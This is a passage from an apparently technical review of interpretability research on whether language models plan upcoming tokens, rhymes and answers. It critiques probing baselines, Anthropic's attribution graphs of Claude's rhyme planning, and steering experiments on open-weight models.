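Training adjusts $W_k$ and $\mathbf{b}_k$ to make the average of $-\log p_k(x_{i+k}\mid\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i})$ as small as possible. In this simple form, each layer and each distance needs its own probe. The researchers then score the probe on $M$ new positions by counting how often its top guess is right:

$$\text{accuracy}_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_v p_k(v\mid\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i})=x_{i+k}\big]$$

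Top-5 accuracy, a more lenient score, is the share of cases in which the right token is among the probe's top five predictions. In a test for planning, the right token should be the one the model itself goes on to produce, because a human author may have continued the text differently.

A probe's score means little without a baseline, because a lot of text is easy to guess. The weakest baseline always guesses the most common token, which is occasionally right. A better one guesses from the visible text without using the hidden state. For example, a table of common word sequences is enough to guess that "possible" will be the second token after "as soon". A probe should beat this kind of baseline before anyone concludes that the hidden state contains information about upcoming tokens.

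A probe's margin over a text-only baseline depends on how good the baseline is, since a strong enough text-only predictor would match any probe. Beating a weak baseline shows that the network has already done some of the computation needed to predict upcoming words, but this falls far short of showing that it plans.

### The next few tokens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested how much information a single hidden state contains about the next token and the three after it. They trained linear probes on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, using 100,000 positions from its training corpus. One type of probe predicted the later token directly. It needs over 200 million weights for each layer and number of tokens ahead, because GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 entries. The other type needs about 17 million, because it predicted the final-layer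 hidden state at the later position, which GPT-J's own output layer then converted into a token.

At layer 14, in the middle of the network, both versions of the linear probe predicted the token after next correctly about 25% of the time. This was only slightly better than the 20.1% accuracy of a bigram baseline, which used only counts of adjacent tokens in 900,000 documents.

The paper's headline figure, an accuracy of more than 48%, comes from a different method. Pal and colleagues took the hidden state from the end of a prompt such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and transplanted it into an unrelated prompt, replacing the last token's hidden state. If the model then continues with "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried the information. With ordinary prompts like "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", this method produced the correct later token about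 20% of the time at layer 14, no better than the bigram baseline. They then replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to bring out the later token, which roughly doubled the accuracy. It peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token peaked in the last layer.

The 48% accuracy measures how well a token can be predicted from the transplanted state and the tokens in between together, not from the state alone. To test for "York", the researchers give the transplanted run the original state and the token "New", and to test for the fourth token, they supply all three tokens before it. These extra tokens probably explain why accuracy falls so slowly with distance. Within names that span several tokens, it was 44%, 42% and 37% for the second, third and fourth tokens. The natural control would be the same trained prompt with the same tokens in between but no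 transplanted state. The bigram baseline is only a rough substitute for it. The linear probes don't have this problem because they get only the state, and their advantage was only about five percentage points.

The test positions were also easier than average, because the researchers kept only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy for the token after next depended heavily on how predictable the text was, ranging from 26% where the model was less than 30% confident to 95% where it was more than 90% confident. The method may recover some memorised phrases. In the researchers' illustration, the state at the end of "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future" in some of the upper layers. However, accuracy on names was about the same as elsewhere or slightly lower, so Pal and colleagues concluded that information about later tokens is present fairly broadly. They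 don't call this planning, as Hanna and Ameisen point out.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, extended the range to eight tokens and moved to chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, where planning would be useful. They collected reasoning on 12 tasks from Qwen3-32B and from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning is much shorter and more regular, and they treat it as an upper bound on how much planning to expect.

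Their probe uses one set of weights per layer for all eight distances:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathrm{GELU}\big((\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}+\mathbf{e}_k)A\big)B,\qquad p_k=\mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}L)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_k$ is a learned vector that sets how far ahead the probe predicts, $A$ reduces the state to 256 numbers, GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, $B$ expands the result, and $L$ is the language model's frozen output matrix. The 256-number bottleneck limits how much the probe can memorise.

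For the smaller model, the probe's top-5 accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then mostly declined with distance, especially on questions that test knowledge. The first of those two is the ordinary next token, so even with five guesses, the probe exceeded 50% for only one token beyond it. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B.

The exceptions were two tasks, Parity and Cycle, on which the probes predicted tokens well even several steps ahead. In Parity, the model has to say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a long sequence. In Cycle, it gets a list of one-way links between nodes and has to say whether a path connects two of them. But the trained model's reasoning on both tasks follows a fixed pattern. For Cycle, it writes a numbered list with one link per line, so the next line number and the arrow are easy to predict. As with the model that outputs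 0, 2, 4, 6, the probes can predict later tokens simply because the text is regular.

### The topic of the next paragraph

A model could have a rough idea of what comes next without having settled on any words, so exact tokens may be the wrong thing to look for. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, therefore tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from the hidden states at the double line break before it. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, write about a million texts, and decoded those states with two methods.

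The first method needs no training. The researchers take the hidden states at the break from all layers, insert them into a copy of the model whose prompt is otherwise blank, and have it generate text. The second method is a linear map from the hidden states to a text embedding, a vector that summarises the meaning of a passage. A separate decoder can turn this vector back into text.

They gave the model a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph as a baseline. This is more informative than a comparison with chance because it shows how many tokens would have to be revealed to do as well as the hidden state. They measured the similarity between the decoded and the real paragraph on a scale where 1 means the same direction in embedding space. A blank prompt scored 0.20, and five revealed tokens scored 0.50. The transplanted states scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. When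 the model had the full context and wrote the paragraph again, it scored 0.82. The hidden state at the break was therefore about as useful for predicting the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens.

Most of the recovered information concerns the paragraph's topic. A second language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be in a related field or closer, compared with 4% for the blank prompt and 51% for ten revealed tokens. Only 3% shared details and some supporting facts with the real paragraph. The transplanted states did better on details, at 15%, but their paragraphs varied widely, with some close to the real one and others on a different subject. Some of the topic information could also come from ordinary next-token prediction, because the state at the break has to predict the paragraph's first token, which can reveal the subject.

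Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next paragraph's topic appears in the hidden states. They had Gemma 2 9B, which treats the full stop and the line break as separate tokens, write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They transplanted states from positions around the break and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly myopic and mostly forms its representation of a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph.

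The low values before the break are weaker evidence against planning than they appear. A state from the middle of a paragraph makes the model finish that paragraph, even if the state also contains information about the next one. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that there may still be a plan their methods can't decode, possibly spread over several tokens.

They also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the line break after the prompt. The decoded outline matched the text's general subject at least loosely in 61% of cases, but shared even basic details in only 24%. The subject matches are unsurprising, because the prompts gave the title and a list of topics to cover.

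### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, make the boldest claim in this group. They trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the answer:

| Property | The model's task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer an ordinary request | Number of tokens |
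| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in steps | Number of steps |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Which of five options |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the choice is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a side | Whether the verdict fits the facts |

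They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned for chat. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. The predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the fine-tuned models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. The probes predicted the other four properties better than chance in both versions. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, less accurately, on another dataset for the same task. Within each model family, larger models gave better results.

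Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of the answer as soon as they have read the prompt, but they compared their classifiers only with random guessing. A request to explain why oceans matter gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. A classifier given only the prompt's text could pick up on both differences. Whether the model answers correctly also depends partly on how hard the question is, which is a property of the prompt. Without a text-only baseline, it's difficult to tell how much of the result reflects a planned answer rather than the prompt.

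A smaller problem is that the test set seems, from the researchers' description, to include some of the examples they added from partway through the answers, cut off several tokens before the revealing word. If so, the scores partly reflect hidden states computed after the model had processed part of the answer.

One comparison measured the probes against the models' own estimates of how long their answers would be, rather than against chance. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. The hidden states therefore contain information about length that the models' estimates don't reflect, though this information could still be about the request.

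Xu and colleagues found this kind of shortcut when they trained probes to predict the total length of a chain of thought from its first few hidden states. The predictions were reliable only on Parity and Subsum, a task that asks for the largest sum of numbers from a list when no two chosen numbers can be neighbours. In both tasks, the reasoning goes through the input item by item, so its length follows from the length of the input. The predictions failed on Cycle, where the length depends on how far apart two nodes are, which the model can't determine without tracing the path.

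They also probed for the final answer. On Parity, the probe was at chance for nearly the whole chain of thought. For the smaller model, it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 when one digit remained to be counted, and 0.97 once the model had counted that digit. For Qwen3-32B the values were 0.51 and 0.94. In the two problems printed in the paper, the target digit makes up roughly half the sequence, so the running count is a poor predictor of the final result until every digit is counted. The model could have attended to the last digit earlier, since it was in the prompt all along, but apparently it didn't take that digit into account until the count reached it.

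On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often read the answer within the first few tokens. This is not surprising, since Qwen3-32B can answer 77.6% of the common-sense questions correctly without any chain of thought, and 82.3% with one. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague gist, because on almost every task it was less accurate than asking the model to answer directly. Still, when they skipped the reasoning on problems where the probe was very confident at the start, average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. They skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on no Parity problems.

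This is good evidence that models don't work out the result of a long calculation before they write it down. It is weaker evidence against planning in general, because a plan needn't include the result. Someone who decides to count the digits one by one has a plan but doesn't yet know the answer. Conversely, an answer that a probe can read early may shape the explanation that precedes it, as when a model works backwards from a hint. Finding the answer with a probe doesn't show whether this has happened.

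### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Better baselines would remove some of these doubts. For rhyme, a useful control is to run the same kind of probe on ordinary text. But no baseline can show that the model uses the information a probe detects. A network may compute a feature at a position where it has no use, simply because the same weights compute it at other positions, as Rofin and colleagues found in OthelloGPT.

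The transplants by Pal and Pochinkov partly answer this objection, since the model's own layers turn the transplanted state into text. However, the receiving prompt is blank or irrelevant, so the model has little else to use. In normal use, the model also has the whole prompt and may rely on that instead of the state.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the normal case in their animal experiment, using a task from Dong and colleagues. They started with 1,000 story openings and kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more. Random guessing among four equally common animals would give an F1 score of about 0.25. Their probes scored well above that for Llama-3-8B, reproducing the original result. Probes for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored close to 0.6, and those for the other Qwen3 models scored below 0.5.

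Yet when they swapped in the final-token hidden states from another prompt, that prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The swap covered every layer, so the first generated token was always the other prompt's. The animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases, sometimes to one that matched neither prompt's.

The simplest explanation is that the model chooses the animal only when it is about to write it, using the opening sentence, which the swap leaves in place. A pond setting makes a frog more likely, so the probe can predict it at the end of the prompt and the model can choose it ten tokens later. The model may instead choose early but store the choice at several positions. One could check this by also swapping the states of the instruction that follows the opening sentence. The instruction has the same words in both prompts, so the positions would line up.

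Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at successive points in the answer. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as a global plan, followed by local word choice and then a final stage in which the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer. If so, later tokens would have to retrieve the plan from an earlier position, since the states in the middle carry less of it. However, swapping the states at the end of the prompt, the obvious place to retrieve it from, had little effect.

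The negative result is less secure for Llama-3-8B, which matters most because it is the only model that both teams tested. Hanna and Ameisen note that the swap worked better on it than on the other models, although still in fewer than 10% of cases. The probe was mediocre on several Qwen3 models, so there was less evidence of planning to refute in those models. Dong and colleagues had left the causal question open and named it as a primary challenge for later research.

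Even a successful swap would have shown only forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that the models wrote generic sentences. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage where a father and daughter are polishing their car. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written the words before "fox" without planning to write "fox".

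## Attribution graphs of rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike a probe, an attribution graph can reveal a planned word that researchers didn't think to look for. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes, but concluded that it does.

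### Building the graph

The method comes from Ameisen and colleagues, and its main component is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one feed-forward layer. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the hidden state at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{h}^{\ell}$ is the hidden state that the features at layer $\ell$ read, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ their activities, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ the imitation of the true feed-forward output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, then

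$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\mathbf{h}^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

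The first term penalises inaccurate imitation and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature is penalised only slightly more than a moderately active one, so training favours a few strong features over many weak ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a substantial part of what the feed-forward layers do.

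The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and an ordinary transcoder represents each of those steps separately. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features at the first layer. But the original model may actually go through those steps. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that in this example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in a way that the shorter graph hides. It's therefore risky to use such a graph to infer exactly which layer a plan forms in.

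Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which on its own is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore use a local replacement model, which adds error nodes to correct for the difference from the original and holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed.

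In this model, the weight of the link from source $s$ to target $t$ adds up everything the source writes between its own layer and the target's:

$$w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\ell}_{s\to t}\,W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $J^{\ell}_{s\to t}$ describes how a vector at the source's position and layer $\ell$ reaches the target, either through the fixed attention patterns or by staying in the hidden state. The source's contribution to the target is the weight multiplied by the source's activity. Suppose a "rabbit" feature receives 4 units from rhyme features, 2 from "carrot" features and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 7, and more than half comes from the rhyme features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had used much the same logic with ordinary transcoders.

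A short prompt can still produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each link, scale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and call the resulting matrix $P$. The total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

$$B=P+P^2+P^3+\cdots=(I-P)^{-1}-I$$

Lindsey and colleagues keep only the nodes and links that most influence the output word. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. They then group the remaining features by hand. In a graph about an acronym, for instance, they treated three features that responded to different forms of "digital" as one node, because only the word's first letter mattered. Since this grouping requires judgement, they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention,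 which reduced the risk of choosing groups to suit the results.

The interventions take place in the original model. The researchers set a group of features to new values, often negative multiples of the original ones, and write the changed contribution into a range of layers. They then run the model normally from the last of those layers. Within the range, the effects agree with the graph by construction, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of a change in the local replacement and the original model, they were similar one layer later but differed considerably more over further layers. Tests on the output are therefore especially important for planning, since a plan may have to pass through many layers before it affects a word.

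### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, Claude continued: "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues first traced the word "rabbit". If Claude had improvised, the graph should have shown two influences meeting at the end of the line, one favouring words that rhyme and one favouring words that make sense after "starving". An important part of the path instead ran through the line break before the second line:

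1. Features active at "it" activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. Other features favoured words with the "ab" sound of "grab".
3. The candidates raised the activity of "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme, and these made "rabbit" the most likely output.

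The features at the line break in step 2 represent a word without causing Claude to write it immediately, since the line begins with "His". The "say rabbit" features in step 3, about seven tokens later, directly promote the word. The researchers also found a feature in the late layers that makes "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. They suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure why they are so common.

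This path fits the condition for forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for "like", three words before the rhyme. The same "rabbit" features at the line break activated a group of comparison features, which tend to be active just before phrases such as "like a". A comparison lets a line about a man's hunger end in "rabbit", whereas the line could end in "habit" without one.

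The line break is a convenient place for a plan because every token of the second line can attend to it. In several of their case studies, Lindsey and colleagues noticed that Claude stores important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. They also found that in many graphs, the important features are in the earlier layers at earlier positions but in all layers at the last position. This fits the rule that later positions can use a state only in layers above the one where it formed.

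### Changing features at the line break

In the first set of interventions, the researchers changed features at the line break and measured how likely Claude was to end the line with various words. They suppressed features for the candidate words and the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

They then intervened at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature. They had found this feature in a different poem, and it responds to the word "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelled. The last word of the line changed only when they intervened at the line break. This result is the opposite of improvisation as Nainani and colleagues define it.

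The experiment shows that Claude reads the planned word from the line break on this prompt, but the negative results are weaker evidence that Claude could not have used a plan stored elsewhere. The "rabbit" features are active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere may remove little. Injecting "green" elsewhere is more informative, but Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during their interventions. If the same was true here, attention would have stayed on the line break, and a word injected at a position that received no attention could not have reached the end of the line.

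When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude replaced the intermediate word "like" with wording that suited "habit". They also had Claude regenerate the whole second line under each of the earlier interventions, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word occurred. The new lines often had a different structure that led up to the new ending. Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and one ending in "green", which no longer rhymed, when they injected "green".

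In the last experiment, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems and let Claude write the next line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", Claude originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit".

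Some successes are less smooth. In the "green" line of a poem about a bot named Claude, the bot tries "to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense. Lindsey and colleagues also present a line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit". Either they counted some close matches or they included this example by mistake, so the 70% may include lines that don't end in the exact word. The example also suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word. That matters for a theory of rhyme, because "hare" and "rabbit" mean nearly the same thing but rhyme with different words.

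### Whether "carrot" is enough to explain "rabbit"

Claude could have ended the line with "rabbit" without planning to. Because rabbits are popularly thought to eat carrots, reading "carrot" could activate "rabbit" features. This could make a starving animal a natural comparison for hunger, and Claude could then choose "rabbit" because it was already on topic and happened to rhyme. In that case, Claude would have chosen the ending only when it reached the end of the line, and "rabbit" would have influenced the earlier words only as part of the subject matter.

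"Carrot" may well have influenced the choice, but that wouldn't undermine the case for planning, because a good plan for this line needs a word that both rhymes and fits the subject. Anthropic describes the candidates as on-topic words that rhyme. The priming objection holds only if the sound played no part until the last word. In the graph, rhyme features activate the candidates at the line break, which is some evidence against this. The candidates also include "habit", which carrots don't bring to mind. But a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the interventions matter more.

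Suppressing "rabbit" does not answer the objection, because a model that had merely associated rabbits with carrots would also lose its preference for "rabbit" and choose another rhyme at the end. The change in the rest of the line is also weak evidence of planning. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model would be less likely to write "like a starving", and after writing something else, it could pick whichever rhyme fitted. "Habit" would be a reasonable choice whether or not the model had planned it. The effect on "like" shows that the "rabbit" features influence an earlier word, as backward planning requires, but they could do this by representing the topic rather than a planned rhyme.

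The interventions on rhyme sounds are more relevant. If Claude retrieved the sound of "it" only at the end of the next line, suppressing rhyme features at the line break should have little effect on that line's last word. The suppression did change the last word, so the sound already matters before the line begins. Claude could still be improvising, though, if the line break stores a copy of the sound and Claude uses it to choose the word only at the end of the line.

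The "green" injections are the best evidence that features at the line break do more than set a topic. Claude usually ended the line with "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. If the features only set a topic, Claude could have mentioned something green early in the line and still finished with a rhyme, as in "The green fields slept throughout the night". Most first lines in a random sample of poems also have nothing to do with rabbits or carrots. So a word represented at the line break can act as a target, and Claude can write a line that ends with it.

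However, the injections show what Claude does with a target once it is active, not how "rabbit" became active in the original couplet, which is what the objection is about. Changing the first line would test this. If "He saw a parcel and had to grab it" still activates "rabbit" at the line break, "carrot" isn't necessary. If "He saw a carrot and had to eat" does not activate it, "carrot" isn't sufficient without the rhyme. Together, these results would largely answer the objection for this couplet.

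### Poems without visible plans

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may not have planned in the others, but it's quite plausible that the transcoder missed some plans, because it leaves out a lot. Its features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A search for one "rabbit" feature could therefore miss a plan that a more specialised feature represents, and a rare rhyme might have no feature.

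The figure of one half depends on which plans the transcoder can detect, and the 70% from the injection test measures how often Claude follows a target that researchers have supplied, so neither estimates how often Claude plans. Claude might be able to write towards a word represented at the line break in most poems, but only sometimes represent one there without intervention.

The couplet is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and say their choice of cases is biased by what their tools can handle. The team expected improvisation, so it is less likely that they searched for a poem to confirm a belief in planning, but the poem still may not be representative. According to Anthropic, interpreting a graph takes a person a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, so studying graphs for hundreds of poems would have been a lot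 of work. The injections are much easier to repeat, and other teams have since run similar tests on open models.

The graphs also don't explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the interesting step, in which attention finds that name because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

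The couplet's graph doesn't show how Claude identifies "it" as the part of the line to rhyme with, or how it determines when to write "rabbit". The "rabbit" features are active from the start of the second line, but the word comes only at the end, so something must track the metre, the grammar or both to determine when the line is ready for its last word. If this happens in the attention patterns, as seems likely, the graph treats as given one of the main things that a theory of planning should explain.

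### A planned rhyme in a newer model

Anthropic has since reported a planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method that requires neither a transcoder nor an attribution graph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to a general audience that July, introduces the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ affects the final-layer states at $t$ and all later positions $t'$, and average over 1,000 texts:

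$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then multiply a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and pass the result through the model's output layer, which gives a score for every token. Since the average includes later positions, the lens can reveal a word before the model is about to write it. The lens also assigns each token a direction in the hidden state, so researchers can replace one word with another by swapping how strongly the state points in their two directions and leaving everything else unchanged.

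The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the intervention changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

This is useful support for the 2025 result because the lens avoids two of that result's weaknesses. It doesn't depend on a transcoder having learned a feature for the planned word, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which features belong together. However, each direction in the lens stands for a single token, so the basic version can't directly represent a planned word made up of several tokens.

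The example is weaker in other respects. The researchers made the swap at every position, so it doesn't show that the plan takes effect at the start of the line, as the position test with "green" did for Haiku. The changed word also comes immediately before the rhyme, whereas "like" came three words before "rabbit". The priming objection applies again, because soldiers suggest fighting much as carrots suggest rabbits, and "morning" is naturally associated with "light". The swap shows that a representation of the coming rhyme can affect the word before it, but one couplet can't show how often this happens or whether the effect extends over a whole line.

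To test the wider importance of these directions, the researchers also removed the ten most active ones at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5, while its answers to multiple-choice questions barely changed. The loss of planned rhymes may have contributed to the poor sonnets, but much of the damage probably had other causes, because summaries and translations also got worse and neither requires rhyme.

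## Steering and patching rhymes in open-weight models

Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private, so outside researchers cannot repeat its rhyme experiments on Claude. They can run similar tests on a larger scale with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three studies from 2026 did so using couplets and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but do little to prepare for it. Ma and Rui found that only one of 14 models relies on rhyme information at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented its planned word.

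The first study began as a cheap check on Anthropic's result, with computing costs of $600 to $800. The team argued in a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, that Anthropic had offered evidence from only one prompt. In fact, Anthropic had also tested injections in 25 poems. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author, commented that the work wouldn't be groundbreaking but could use very simple techniques to confirm what Anthropic had found with very elaborate ones.

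### Steering towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as words in *-ight*, *-ake* and *-oat*, and combined them into 20 pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. Each vector follows the formula given earlier, $\mathbf{s}_{1\to2}=1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1)$, where each average is over one family's 85 lines. Features common to both sets, such as the style of a first line, should cancel out, leaving mostly the difference between the rhyme families. The researchers added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position where steering worked best, which may slightly inflate the results.

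The experiments covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, nearly all in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Each model wrote a second line for each test line 50 times, which gave 1,000 couplets per rhyme family and another 1,000 per steered pair. Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than base models. When steered toward a new rhyme, most models produced it about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

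The results barely changed when the researchers used only test lines whose last word is a single token in every model. This suggests that the vector doesn't just insert a piece of spelling, as it could if a model split "night" and "light" into a first letter and a shared token "ight". Of the rhyming words, 72% are single tokens in Gemma2, and 51% are in Qwen3 and Llama 3.

Steering towards a particular word worked less well. After a first line ending in "tight", Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards "light" or "night" with vectors added to their activations. This changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. These models may therefore represent mainly a rhyme sound at the end of the first line and choose the word later, whereas Claude's features stood for individual words. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words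 emerges as models get larger. However, they computed these vectors from only a handful of prompts, so poor vectors may explain the weak effect.

### The regeneration test

A change in the final rhyme is at most evidence of forward planning. To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of the second line leads towards its rhyme. For example, given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". In the regeneration test, the researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", leaving the model only "And stood for years, enduring every". The model succeeded if it supplied a word ending in *-ick*.

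Some successes will happen by chance. Let $R_{ab}$ be the share of lines written to rhyme with family $a$ for which the model now supplies a word from family $b$. The regeneration rate averages the cases where the two families match, and the chance level averages those where they differ:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{a}R_{aa},\qquad \text{chance}=\frac{1}{90}\sum_{a\neq b}R_{ab}$$

Each family has the same weight in both averages, so common line endings such as "night" don't raise the rate above chance by themselves. If lines written for a rhyme led back to it 12% of the time, and to any given other rhyme 2% of the time, the middle of the line would be making the right rhyme six times as likely. (These two percentages are only an illustration.)

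All 23 models scored above chance. Lines that a model wrote under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to the original. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were close both on average and for individual rhyme families.

The line about the brick house is not a convincing case of preparation, though. "Enduring every" would normally be followed by a word like "storm" or "hardship", and "trick" looks like it was chosen only for the rhyme. When the researchers steered Gemma2 9B towards *-ain*, it tended to write "enduring sun and rain", in which "sun and" makes "rain" very likely. A rate above chance requires only that some lines resemble the second case, so the model may have improvised the rhyme in many others.

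The researchers also measured where in the second line steering starts to matter. At each token they compared the unsteered probabilities $p$ with the steered probabilities $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_{v}p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical, and they counted any value above 1 as high. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all", but the overall probabilities stayed similar. The first high value came later, at a comma. Larger models had a greater share of high values in the second line, but model size made much less difference to how early the first one came. Among models that rhymed reliably, those with an earlier effect didn't rhyme better. Sometimes the rhyming word came before the line could naturally end.

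### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

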